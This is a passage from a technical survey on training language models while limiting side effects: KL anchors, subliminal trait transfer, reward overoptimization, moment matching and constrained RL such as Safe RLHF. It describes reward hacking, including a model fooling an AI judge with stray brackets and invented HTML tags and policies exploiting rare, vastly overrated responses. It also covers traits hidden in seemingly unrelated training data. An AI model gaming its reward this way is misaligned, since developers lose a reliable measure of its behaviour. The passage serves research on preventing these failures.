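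The same study trained four models with RL, using rewards from automatic checks of the answers. Their alignment scores moved by 1.53 points on average, compared with 4.96 for supervised fine-tuning of the same models. This fits the pattern in *RL's Razor*, but the RL runs included a small KL penalty (β = 0.005), so the comparison can't separate the effect of the algorithm from that of the KL penalty.

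### Traits hidden in the training data

A KL penalty can also block side effects that no inspection of the training data would reveal. In subliminal learning, a "student" model picks up a trait from a "teacher" model by training on text that seems unrelated to it. For example, a teacher with a preference for owls can pass it on through lists of numbers, which contain no mentions of owls to filter out.

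In *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026) instructed teacher models to love a particular animal and had them either continue number sequences or solve grade-school math problems step by step. They removed every example that mentioned the animal and trained students on the rest. Each student started from the same model as its teacher. To measure the trait, they asked the students questions such as "What is your favorite animal?" and recorded the probability that the answer began with the teacher's favorite, averaged over training.

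The proposed remedy, liminal training, adds a forward KL penalty with a weight of 1 for the first of three passes through the data, then lowers the weight steadily to zero. Across five models, the penalty reduced the average rise in the animal's probability from 3.0 percentage points to 0.2 after training on number sequences, and from 3.32 to 0.85 after training on math solutions. The students' math accuracy still rose by 22.2 points, compared with 23.0 without the penalty. Results varied across models. Llama 3 8B's accuracy rose by 27.5 points instead of 34.8, and the animal's probability in Gemma 3 4B still rose by 4.14 points.

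A second experiment used a more visible trait. The teacher solved math problems in French, and the researchers then asked the student questions in English. They compared several schedules for the penalty:

| Training | Answers in French, averaged over training | Math accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5% | 29.3% |
| No penalty | 74.6% | 59.1% |
| Penalty in the first pass only | 7.3% | 56.4% |
| Liminal training | 5.5% | 51.8% |
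| Constant penalty | 4.3% | 38.2% |
| Penalty in the last pass only | 39.1% | 42.0% |

The constant penalty kept the student's answers in English but eliminated most of the gain in math. A penalty in the first pass alone prevented nearly all of the French and preserved most of the gain. The 39.1% in the last row includes two passes with no penalty, so it is less informative than it looks. But late anchoring also left the student worse at math, which is a good reason to anchor early. Yanagisawa and colleagues don't know why early anchoring works better.

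They also tried to transmit misalignment this way but couldn't do so reliably, so they couldn't test whether the penalty would stop it. The results so far cover animal preferences and one language habit.

### Reward overoptimization

Training did not reward these students for liking owls, so the KL penalty only had to counter an accidental side effect. In RL, the reward itself can favor bad behavior, in which case it opposes the penalty throughout training.

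Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied this with GPT-3 models. Human judgments were too expensive to collect in the quantities they needed, so a large "gold" reward model played the part of the humans. Smaller reward models learned to imitate its preferences, and a language model trained on their scores. As training went on, the score from the imitation kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. With *d* as the square root of the reverse KL divergence from the initial model, the gold score followed the curve

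$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \ln d)$$

where *a* and *b* are constants fitted to the data. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at *d* = *e*<sup>*a*/*b* − 1</sup>. Beyond that point, more training makes the model worse by the gold standard even as its measured reward improves.

Adding a KL penalty didn't change the gold score at any given KL divergence. It only made training settle at an earlier point on the curve. Gao and colleagues compared this to early stopping, because a developer could have had the same result by training without a penalty and saving the model sooner. They warned that the finding might depend heavily on their training settings.

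Early stopping is a poor substitute for an anchor in supervised fine-tuning. When Yanagisawa and colleagues stopped training early, usually near the end of the first pass through the data, the student models still picked up the teacher's trait. In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, models had often drifted substantially by the time they had learned their task.

Gao and colleagues also found that KL is a poor way to compare optimization methods. Picking the best of *n* responses reached a given gold score with far less KL than RL did. They noted that a very small but well-targeted change could substantially alter a model's behavior within a small KL budget.

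### Why heavy-tailed errors defeat the penalty

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, turned this possibility into a theorem. The name refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They treat the learned reward as the sum of a response's true value and an error. The result depends on how quickly large rewards become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding a threshold *t* eventually shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of *t*. In that case, a model can earn an enormous average reward while staying almost identical to the reference:

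1. Choose a high threshold *t*, and let *q* be the probability that a response from the reference model scores above it.
2. Raise the total probability of those responses from *q* to *c*/*t*, where *c* is any fixed number, and leave the proportions within each group unchanged.
3. The average reward rises by about *c* or more, because a share *c*/*t* of responses now scores above *t*.
4. The KL cost is at most about (*c*/*t*) ln(1/*q*).
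5. With a heavy tail, ln(1/*q*) grows more slowly than *t*, so the cost approaches zero as *t* increases, while the gain in reward remains.

Since *c* can be arbitrarily large, no KL budget above zero limits the reward. The table shows the KL divergence needed to gain at least about 10 units of reward in this way. The chance of exceeding *t* is 1/*t*³ in the heavy-tailed case and *e*<sup>−*t*</sup> in the light-tailed case.

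| Threshold *t* | Share of responses above it after training | KL, heavy tail (nats) | KL, light tail (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

When the reward error has a heavy tail, the policy can raise its reward with the least KL divergence by very rarely producing a response that is vastly overrated. Almost all other responses stay the same, so if true value has a light tail, its average ends up no better than the reference model's. The exponential tilt is also undefined in this case, because its normalizing constant *Z* is infinite and the objective has no maximum.

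With light tails, limiting KL divergence also limits the reward. If the error is also independent of true value, and true value has no upper bound, weakening the penalty can raise true value without limit. Independence is a strong assumption, though. For example, a reward model that overrates long answers makes errors that depend on the answer. Kwa and colleagues suspect that such dependence explains the decline Gao's group observed.

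They looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and mostly found distributions close to normal. They then searched for text that one of the models would badly overrate. The best example they found scored about 1.9 points above average, but it was very improbable. Producing it 1% of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. A stronger search might find worse examples. A reward with a fixed maximum, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, rules out this failure.

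The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training may never find them. Kwa and colleagues think reward and KL are more likely to grow together when β is fixed. They are more worried about controllers that hold KL at a target, like the one Ziegler and colleagues used. Once KL reaches the target, the model can still gain reward by making its rare exploits more extreme, even if its ordinary responses get worse.

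### Changing the search or the reward

In 2025 and 2026, researchers looked for protection beyond the KL penalty. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) start from the idea that exploits tend to be fragile. In one run, a model learned to fool a language-model judge with extra brackets and invented HTML tags. A small change to such a response could lose the reward, while a good answer still earns it when reworded.

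They therefore penalize the squared length of the reward's gradient with respect to the model's parameters, which steers training toward regions where small changes matter little. To estimate the effect of this penalty, the algorithm computes the gradient, moves the parameters slightly along it, computes it again and takes the difference. For a Qwen 2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, the results were:

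| Source of reward | Measure | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward model | Win rate against reference answers | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| Language model as judge | Math accuracy | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |
| Rule-based check | Math accuracy | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |

The KL penalty helped a lot when the model could fool the source of the reward. When a rule-based check supplied the reward, the penalty made little difference here, and in a model a third of the size it lowered accuracy from 52.1% to 44.2%.

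The first row also complicates the 2022 early-stopping result. Ackermann and colleagues stopped every run early based on its win rate during training, and the KL penalty still beat no penalty. They compared the best models from each method rather than models at equal KL, so this doesn't contradict Gao's curve, but in their setting the penalty had a benefit beyond that of early stopping.

The gradient penalty can also miss errors in the reward that span a broad, flat region, and it might then lead training straight there. It has no reference model, so it doesn't directly protect behavior that the reward ignores. A developer who replaced KL with the gradient penalty might get less reward hacking but more of other side effects.

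Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, object to anchoring more generally. A KL penalty shrinks the region that training searches but leaves the same flawed reward in charge. If the reward favors long answers, for example, a penalized model still learns to write longer answers, only to a lesser degree. They include a bound that makes the limits of closeness explicit. If *h* is the size of the reward's error on a response, then for any λ above zero,

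$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[h] \le \frac{1}{\lambda}\Big( D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \parallel \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \ln \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e^{\lambda h}\big] \Big).$$

An anchor controls the first term but cannot reduce the second, which depends on the reward's errors on the reference model's own responses. If those errors have a heavy tail, the second term is infinite and the bound provides no guarantee.

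Their alternative is to find the model with the smallest worst-case regret across all reward functions within some distance of the learned one. Regret is how far a model falls short of the best model for a given reward function. In tests on a small model, a separate evaluator's score peaked at 1.43, compared with 1.27 for GRPO without a KL penalty. They didn't compare it with a KL-penalized run. At its peak score, the model was about 32 nats from the reference. At that distance, the KL guarantee can limit only behaviors that the reference shows less than about once in 100 trillion responses.

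Developers can also keep correcting the reward. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) repeatedly collected new preferences on the current model's responses, then retrained both the reward model and the language model. They used a very small KL penalty throughout. Overoptimization generally shrank from round to round, and keeping the preference data from all earlier rounds helped most. Some overoptimization remained after four rounds in every variant they tried.

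### Faults in the reference model

Even a perfect anchor preserves the reference model's faults along with its strengths. In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, supervised fine-tuning without a penalty improved alignment scores in 28 of 60 comparisons and worsened them in 30. Stronger KL penalties tended to undo both the improvements and the declines. In the French experiment, the anchor helped because the reference model already answered English questions in English. If it had answered them in French, the same penalty would have preserved that behavior.

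Removing a common fault can require little KL divergence. If a reference model flatters users in 30% of its responses, reducing that to 1% requires at least 0.31 nats of reverse KL. But the KL penalty doesn't push the model toward this change, so the developer has to notice the fault and train against it.

Ackermann and colleagues also tested reference resets, which periodically replace the frozen copy with the current model. On a summarization task, resets raised a small model's win rate from 62.2% to 78.1%, a larger improvement than weakening an ordinary KL penalty could achieve. But after each reset, the penalty also preserves any side effects the model has picked up so far.

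## Moment matching: fixing chosen statistics and changing little else

Moment matching lets a developer directly specify how often a behavior should occur, which a KL penalty does not. The developer picks a few features, sets their required averages, and looks for the model with those averages that is closest to the reference. For example, a publisher might want half the lawyers in a model's stories to be women and the stories to stay the same otherwise.

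### The closest distribution with the required averages

For a single prompt, the problem is

$$\min_{\pi}\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \parallel \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[\phi_i(y)] = \mu_i \;\; \text{for each } i$$

where φ<sub>i</sub> is a feature and μ<sub>i</sub> is the moment it should have. Khalifa and colleagues took this problem from statistics and applied it to language models. As long as the required averages can occur together, the answer is an exponential tilt (in extreme cases, the limit of a series of tilts):

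$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{\sum_i w_i \phi_i(y)}$$

To see why, take any other distribution *c* with the same averages. The logarithm of π\*/π<sub>ref</sub> is a weighted sum of the features minus a constant, so it has the same average under *c* as under π\*. It follows that

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(c \parallel \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(c \parallel \pi^*) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^* \parallel \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

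Every other solution is therefore further from the reference, by exactly its own divergence from π\*.

A KL penalty also leads to an exponential tilt, with the reward divided by β in place of the weighted sum of features. In moment matching, the developer chooses the feature frequencies, which determine the weights. Korbak and colleagues point out that ordinary reward maximization can't express a target like "50% of texts mention a woman", because the reward is computed for one text at a time.

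Finding the *w*'s requires no fine-tuning, only samples from the reference model. Khalifa and colleagues draw a large batch, give each sample the weight *e*<sup>Σ*w*φ</sup>, and adjust the *w*'s until the weighted averages are close to the targets.

### Formal tone and refusals

Suppose a model answers some prompt in a formal tone 20% of the time. It refuses in 6% of its formal responses and 1% of its informal ones, so its overall refusal rate is 2%. The developer wants a formal tone in 80% of responses.

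In a batch of 1,000 samples, about 200 are formal. Giving each of those a weight of 16 and the rest a weight of 1 makes the formal share 3,200 out of 4,000, or 80%. The tilt weight is therefore ln 16, or about 2.77, and the divergence is

$$0.8 \ln \frac{0.8}{0.2} + 0.2 \ln \frac{0.2}{0.8} \approx 0.83 \text{ nats.}$$

The tilt changes nothing within the formal or informal group, so 6% of formal responses and 1% of informal ones are still refusals. But the formal group is now four times as large, so the overall refusal rate rises to 0.8 × 6% + 0.2 × 1% = 5%. The developer never asked for more refusals, but no model with 80% formal responses is closer to the reference than this one.

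The developer can prevent the rise by adding a second constraint that keeps refusals at 2%:

| | Reference | Formal tone at 80% | Formal tone at 80%, refusals at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal responses | 20% | 80% | 80% |
| Refusals overall | 2% | 5% | 2% |
| Refusals among formal responses | 6% | 6% | 2.4% |
| Refusals among informal responses | 1% | 1% | 0.4% |
| KL from the reference (nats) | 0 | 0.832 | 0.844 |

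The second constraint adds only 0.012 nats, too little to justify leaving it out, but the developer has to think of it. The constraint also makes the model refuse less often in both tones. If some of the formal refusals were appropriate, a constraint on the overall rate may remove those too.

In this example, the side effect on any other behavior, whether or not anyone measures it, is the change in the formal share (60 percentage points) times the difference in that behavior's rate between formal and informal responses. For refusals, that is 0.6 × 5 = 3 percentage points. A developer can therefore estimate side effects before training by reweighting samples from the reference model and measuring the behaviors that seem important.

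### From the target to a trained model

The tilt specifies a distribution but provides no direct way to sample from it, because a language model writes one token at a time and the features apply to finished texts. Khalifa and colleagues therefore train a copy of the reference model to imitate the tilted distribution. The reference model generates the first samples, and the algorithm weights each one by its score under the tilt divided by its probability under the sampling model. Once the copy is closer to the tilted distribution than the sampling model is, the copy takes over the sampling.

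One test of moment matching used a version of GPT-2 that wrote biographies, only 7.4% of them about women. Training with a target of 50% raised the share to about 36%. Another run set targets for four professions at once. Biographies related to science rose from 1.5% to about 20% and those related to art from about 10% to 32%, both with a target of 40%. Science, initially the rarest of the four, fell furthest short of its target. Sports fell from 19.5% to 11.9%, close to its target of 10%, and business started near its target and stayed there.

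The problem seems to lie in the training rather than the target. In *Sampling from Discrete Energy-Based Models with Quality/Efficiency Trade-offs*, Eikema, Kruszewski and colleagues (2021) started from a trained model that should have written only about scientists, half of them women, but 69.0% of its biographies were about scientists and 27.3% were about women. They generated many candidates and randomly discarded those that the model produced too often compared with the tilt. Keeping one candidate in 10 gave 99.7% scientists and 44.8% women, and keeping one in 1,000 gave 99.8% and 49.5%. This corrects the statistics almost completely, but it requires generating up to 1,000 texts for each one used.

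### Ruling a behavior out completely

Sometimes the required average is zero or one, as when no response may contain an insult. Khalifa's group calls this a pointwise constraint because every response must satisfy it. The closest solution sets the probability of every forbidden response to zero and rescales the rest, which is the same as sampling from the reference model and discarding violations. Removing a behavior that appears in 2% of responses produces a KL divergence from the reference model of −ln 0.98, or about 0.02 nats.

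Zhang, Ranganath and Tafvizi (2024), in *Towards Minimal Targeted Updates of Language Models with Targeted Negative Training*, apply this idea to single tokens:

1. Generate responses with the original model and flag the tokens that are unacceptable.
2. At each flagged token, take the original next-token distribution, set the flagged token's probability to zero and rescale the others.
3. At every other token, use the original distribution unchanged.
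4. Train the model to match these distributions, using forward or reverse KL.

Older methods such as unlikelihood training push down the probability of flagged tokens without specifying where it should go. A model that moves all of it to one strange token satisfies such a loss as well as a model that spreads it sensibly. These methods usually add ordinary training on the unflagged tokens, but Zhang and colleagues found that this wasn't enough. They fine-tuned a small model to reply to online comments, used a classifier to flag toxic words in its output, and compared methods that cut toxicity by at least 75%:

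| Method | Toxic outputs | Outputs identical to the original model's | Word repetitions | Stray "??" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 8.2% | 100% | 16 | 4 |
| Negative likelihood | 1.8% | 2.1% | 287 | 136 |
| Unlikelihood | 1.7% | 20.4% | 23 | 1,122 |
| Targeted Negative Training | 1.0% | 39.6% | 21 | 3 |

The last row shows one of several variants. That variant clearly did less damage than the older methods, but it was far from the minimal change. The model always picked its most likely next token, so an exact solution would have left all the nontoxic outputs, about 92% of the total, unchanged. Only 39.6% stayed the same. The advantage was smaller on a second task, reducing made-up content in news summaries. For a 75% reduction, one variant changed the outputs about as much as unlikelihood did, though it produced 67 stray question marks instead of 324.

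The method also depends on annotators flagging every problematic token. Suppose the original model's next word is "idiot" with probability 50%, "colleague" with 30% and "moron" with 20%. If the annotators flag only "idiot", the training target gives "colleague" 60% and "moron" 40%, so the insult they missed becomes twice as likely. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this risk and suggest repeating the process as new problems turn up. The order of the corrections doesn't affect the target, since each one only sets a token's probability to zero and rescales the rest.

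### The relax and reward algorithms

*Calibrating Generative Models to Distributional Constraints* (Smith, Diamant and Trippe, 2025) offers two other ways to train a model toward a set of target averages. Both work for any model that can generate samples and compute their probabilities, including image and protein models.

The reward algorithm follows from the theory. It samples from the reference model, computes the tilt weights, and then runs reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, using Σ*w*φ as the reward and setting β to 1. In the tone example, every formal response would earn a reward of 2.77. Giving a reward of 1 and setting β to 0.36 would have the same optimum, but a developer would have to find that β by trial and error.

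The relax algorithm skips the weights and minimizes

$$L(\pi) = \sum_i \big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\phi_i] - \mu_i\big)^2 + \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \parallel \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

Each step samples a batch from the current model, measures how far the averages are from their targets, estimates the KL divergence and updates the parameters. Sampling noise makes the measured squared gap too large on average, so the algorithm subtracts a correction. The ideal solution is again an exponential tilt, but it stops short of the target. In the tone example, the optimum is 69% formal with β at 0.1 and 79% with β at 0.01. Developers have to try several values of β, so Smith and colleagues recommend starting with the reward algorithm if computing power is limited. They also tested a version with Lagrange multipliers, which did about as well as relax but had one more setting to tune.

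#### Gender in children's stories

In their language experiment, they asked Gemma-2-9B-IT, an open Google model, for children's stories about characters in various professions. Only 18% of the lawyers it wrote about were women. Asking for equal numbers of men and women in the prompt helped, but left a large imbalance. They then fine-tuned a single model on eight professions, using a feature equal to 1 for a female character, −1 for a male one and 0 if a simple program couldn't determine the gender. They required the feature to average zero for each profession.

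Relax removed up to 94% of the imbalance, while the method of Khalifa and colleagues removed about 81%. The reward algorithm did slightly better than Khalifa's method at the same distance from the original model, and relax moved further from the original than either. For the most heavily changed model, forward and reverse KL still summed to less than 1.7 nats per story. A KL limit of that size would still allow a behavior that originally appeared in one in 1,000 stories to appear in about a third of them.

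Smith and colleagues then tested six professions left out of training. The balance improved significantly for four and got worse for two. Training applied both the constraint and the KL term only to the eight original prompts. A developer who wants balance across all professions therefore needs to train on a much wider sample of them, and should test on professions outside that sample.

#### Animals that nobody counted

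The image experiment shows that a model can move close to its targets while getting worse in other ways. Before fine-tuning, 36% of the model's wild animal pictures showed lions and fewer than 7% showed foxes or wolves. Smith and colleagues wanted six species in equal shares. Relax reduced the total variation distance from equal shares, which runs from 0 to 1, from 0.306 to 0.101. But the Fréchet inception distance, a quality score for which lower is better, worsened from 15.9 to 21.0, even after they adjusted the comparison for the new mix of species. Some pictures blended several animals, and about 8% showed none of the six species, including some that showed dogs or cats.

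The choice of features probably contributed to this. Nearly every picture from the original model showed one of the six species, so five of the shares almost determined the sixth, and the researchers set targets for only five. This left cheetahs, the sixth species, in one unconstrained group with pictures that showed none of the six. In the original model, cheetahs outnumbered those other pictures by about 50 to 1, and the exact tilt would have kept that ratio. The trained model produced 10.9% cheetahs and 8.3% pictures of none of the six.

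The KL term was supposed to prevent this, but β was only 0.0001, so an extra nat of divergence added only as much to the loss as missing a target by one percentage point. The reward algorithm effectively sets β to 1, and in this experiment it kept the model close to the original but did not fix the balance at all.

#### Rare behaviors and long lists of constraints

To find out where the algorithms fail, Smith and colleagues tested them on simulated models whose exact answers they could compute. One test was to halve the frequency of a rare type of output. Both algorithms removed 80–90% of the error when the output made up 1 in 100 samples and about half when it made up 1 in 1,000. They did worse still on rarer outputs. Each batch had 100 samples, so most batches contained no examples of the rarest outputs. Larger batches would probably help, but a deployed model's worst behaviors may be much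 rarer than 1 in 1,000.

A second test raised the frequency of many independent features at once, each from 50% to 80%. Relax removed most of the error with up to 1,000 constraints. The reward algorithm worked well with fewer than 10, but with more than 30 it usually couldn't compute the weights, even from 100,000 samples. It can only reweight samples it already has, so to average 80% on 50 features, at least one sample must have 40 or more of them, and only about 1 in 84,000 does. The researchers had the same problem with a protein model and had to cut 99 constraints to 15 before they could use the reward algorithm.

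Long lists of changes also use up the KL budget. Moving one of these features from 50% to 80% requires at least 0.19 nats of KL, so moving 1,000 independent ones requires at least 193 nats. Constraints that only keep a behavior where it was, like the one on refusals in the tone example, can require far less.

### Keeping more than one perspective

Moment matching can also correct a side effect of reward training. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, fine-tuned models toward one side of a disagreement about values, such as individualism over collectivism. The models soon chose that side on almost every new question, which the paper calls default collapse. They also became worse at taking the other side when told to. Llama-3.1 could take either side when instructed on 88% of questions before training and on 0.9% afterward.

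Their remedy keeps the usual objective, reward minus a KL penalty, and adds a limit on how far the mix of perspectives can be from a chosen target. They prove that the limit changes only how often each perspective appears in the best solution. Within each perspective, responses keep the proportions they would have had without the limit. This matches the tone example, except that the starting point is the reward-trained optimum.

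The resulting mix lies between the reward-trained mix *p* and the target *q*. It is proportional to *p*<sup>1−α</sup>*q*<sup>α</sup>, where α rises from 0 to 1 as the limit tightens. If reward training gives one side 98% of responses and the target is an even split, an α of one half reduces the odds from 49:1 to 7:1, which raises the other side's share from 2% to 12.5%.

Dierking and colleagues use a language model to rate each answer's position on a seven-point scale. They ran two experiments, each rewarding one value dimension and setting a target mix of answers on another. The KL divergence from the target mix fell from 0.58 to 0.24 in the first and from 1.12 to 0.67 in the second, so the constraint helped but didn't reach its target. Much of the second improvement came from fewer neutral answers, which the target excluded. The rewarded dimension had no target and collapsed as usual. In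 the first experiment, the model's average probability of choosing the rewarded side rose from 43% to 97%. The reward was meant to cause that shift, but the shift also confirms that a target on one dimension doesn't protect another.

The practical version is also looser than the theory, because it pools answers from many questions before comparing them with the target. A model could meet the target while giving a one-sided answer to each question, as long as the sides balance overall. Dierking and colleagues consider the pooled target more natural, since users rarely ask the same question many times. They haven't yet tested whether the method preserves a model's ability to take the other side on request.

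### Without the KL term

All of these methods combine a targeted constraint, which sets the chosen averages, with a broad KL anchor, which selects one model from the many that have those averages. Without the anchor, a model could satisfy the tone constraint by repeating one formal sentence 80% of the time and one informal sentence the rest.

Khalifa and colleagues ran 17 experiments in which every text had to contain a certain word, cover a topic or fit a category such as "very positive". Plain reinforcement learning, with the constraint as its reward and no KL term, quickly satisfied the constraints but moved very far from GPT-2. One of its texts for the "very positive" category began "This beautiful beautiful quality production quality high quality". A second baseline maximized the tilt's own score as a reward instead of matching the distribution it defines. All 10,000 of its samples contained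 the same sentence, which thanked readers for supporting journalism.

An ordinary KL penalty did better on average but was unstable. In the "very positive" experiment, that same sentence made up 44% of its samples. Khalifa and colleagues' method stayed closest to GPT-2 and had the most varied output overall, though fewer of its texts satisfied the constraints.

In the gender experiment, a model could also take a shortcut and meet the target exactly by writing only stories whose main character has no clear gender, since these score zero. Suppose 80% of the original stories have a male main character, 18% a female one and 2% one of unclear gender. Making every main character's gender unclear would give a KL divergence of 3.9 nats from the original. The closest solution has a divergence of 0.25 nats. It has equal numbers of men and women, and the unclear share rises only to 2.6%.

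## Constrained reinforcement learning: limits on measured costs

Moment matching aims for exact averages, but developers often want only an upper limit. For example, they may want the most helpful model whose responses are harmful no more than 5% of the time. Constrained reinforcement learning maximizes a reward while keeping the average of each measured cost under a limit.

### The constrained problem and its multiplier

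The problem is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[c_i(x,y)] \le b_i \;\; \text{for each } i$$

where *c*<sub>i</sub> is a cost, for example 1 for a harmful response and 0 for a harmless one, and *b*<sub>i</sub> is its limit. Researchers call the general setting a constrained Markov decision process. In it, an agent moves from state to state by choosing actions. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token.

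The usual solution folds the limits into one expression, the Lagrangian:

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = \mathbb{E}[r] - \sum_i \lambda_i \big(\mathbb{E}[c_i] - b_i\big), \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0$$

The algorithm looks for the model that maximizes *L* and the multipliers that minimize it, by alternating between them:

1. Sample responses from the current model and measure their rewards and costs.
2. Update the model with ordinary reinforcement learning, using *r* − Σλ<sub>i</sub>*c*<sub>i</sub> as the reward.
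3. Add to each multiplier a step size times the excess of its cost over the limit, and never let it fall below zero.

Suppose the limit is 5%, the current model gives harmful responses 12% of the time, the multiplier is 0.5 and the step size is 5. The excess is 0.07, so the multiplier rises by 0.35 to 0.85. A harmful response now has to earn 0.85 more reward than a harmless one to be worth as much. With made-up measurements, training might continue like this:

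| Step | Harmful responses | Multiplier before | Multiplier after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 10% | 0.85 | 1.10 |
| 3 | 6% | 1.10 | 1.15 |
| 4 | 3% | 1.15 | 1.05 |
| 5 | 5% | 1.05 | 1.05 |

With a fixed penalty weight, the developer has to guess the right weight in advance, and small errors can change the harmful rate a lot. Suppose the reference model's responses are harmful 12% of the time, harmful responses receive 1 more unit of reward than harmless ones, and training includes a KL penalty with β at 0.1. A fixed weight of 1.1 then gives an optimal model that is harmful 4.8% of the time. With the same weight, the rate would be 99.9% if the reward difference were 2, and 0.03% if it were 0.5. An adjusted multiplier would settle near 2.1 for a difference of 2 and near 0.6 for a difference of 0.5, giving a harmful rate of 5% in both cases.

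In all these cases, harmful behavior increases reward, so training raises the model's harmful rate to the limit. If the reference model has a harmful rate of 1%, a limit of 5% would let fine-tuning raise that rate fivefold without any lasting penalty. To prevent a side effect, a developer therefore needs to set the limit near the reference model's rate.

### Safe RLHF

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, applied this method to a chat model. They worried that a single preference label mixes helpfulness with safety. For example, if someone asks how to become a serial killer, a thorough answer is more helpful than a refusal but less safe. Their crowdworkers therefore ranked answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, after labeling each answer safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. The workers agreed 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety,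 compared with 61.7% when they gave one combined preference.

The researchers trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model on the safety rankings and labels. The labels set the zero point, so a positive cost means a harmful response. Ideally, every response would have a negative cost, but reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that. The researchers instead limited the average cost, to 0 in the first round of training and −3 in the next two.

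The researchers started from Alpaca-7B, an early open chat model. They collected new labels for each round and, from the second round on, added prompts they had written to provoke harmful answers. The share of responses to the evaluation prompts that human evaluators judged harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. The model's Elo ratings, which summarize head-to-head comparisons, rose by 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, people would prefer the new model's answers to Alpaca-7B's about 89% of the time for helpfulness and 80% for harmlessness.

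The new prompts and labels probably explain part of this improvement. A better test of the multiplier is the comparison with seven fixed penalty weights between 0.01 and 100. With GPT-4 as the judge, low weights made the model less harmless, high weights made it less helpful, and the middle weights of 1 and 2 still did worse than the adjusted multiplier. In theory, a fixed weight at the right value has the same optimum, so the main advantage of the multiplier may be that nobody has to find that value.

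Later work has mostly kept the objective and changed how to reach it. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) criticizes *Safe RLHF* for the memory and computation it needs to use a reward model, a cost model and the language model. It builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) returns to a fixed penalty. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) trades reward against cost while the model generates text, without changing the model's parameters. This should avoid side effects of changing shared parameters, but not those of a flawed cost model.

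### Rewards that stop helping

In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) used multipliers to stop training from pushing a reward past the point where it is useful. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on two rewards to continue everyday conversations. One reward, METEOR, measured how closely the wording matched a real person's reply. The other measured whether the reply had the same intent, such as asking a question. A separate evaluation score combined measures of text quality and variety.

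When they trained on either reward alone, the evaluation score rose at first and then fell. The turning points also depended on each other, so the researchers fitted a surface to the scores from all these runs and took its peak, at 0.23 for METEOR and 0.48 for intent. They then compared several uses of these thresholds, all based on PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm:

| Method | Goal | Limit | Result |
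|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Highest weighted sum of rewards | KL from the reference | Worse than the two best constrained methods |
| All-PPO | Highest weighted sum of rewards | Each reward at most its threshold | Unstable and worse than the other constrained methods |
| µ-PPO | Smallest KL from the reference | Each reward at least its threshold | Second best at the end, with intent above its threshold |
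| ξ-PPO | Smallest KL from the reference | Each reward equal to its threshold | Best at the end |

The last method is moment matching with the two rewards as features. Its multipliers can become negative, so that training penalizes a reward that is too high. Lowering the thresholds by 10% sped up early progress but worsened the final score, and raising them by 10% led to overoptimization.

Finding the thresholds requires some way to measure the quality that the rewards are supposed to represent. Moskovitz and colleagues chose their evaluation score because it showed overoptimization, not as a model of human preferences. They also developed a version that searches for the thresholds during a single run, which saved a lot of computation but still needed the evaluation score.

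*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a later, less encouraging test of constrained PPO. The test used Alpaca-7B with learned reward models, and a larger reward model stood in for human judgment. The constraint held the learned reward near its threshold, but the larger model's score kept changing. Many different language models have the same average learned reward, and some of them are much worse than others.

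### One average over many prompts

Like an average KL divergence, an average cost can hide a serious problem with one group of prompts. If 3% of prompts are about medication doses, a model could give a dangerous answer to every one of them and still meet a 5% limit on harmful responses.

Costs on a continuous scale make this worse, because very safe responses can offset unsafe ones. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this safety compensation in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. In their example, the responses to two prompts have costs of −10 and 5. The average is −2.5, so the model meets a limit of zero even though its second response is unsafe. They also started training from a model that met the limit on average while nearly half its responses were unsafe, and the ordinary constraint did not improve it.

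Their method, RePO, changes negative costs to zero, so the two responses above would average 2.5 and violate the limit. Safe responses then train the model only to be more helpful, while unsafe ones also carry a penalty. The penalty weight can only rise, up to a maximum, because extra safety in other responses cannot offset an unsafe one.

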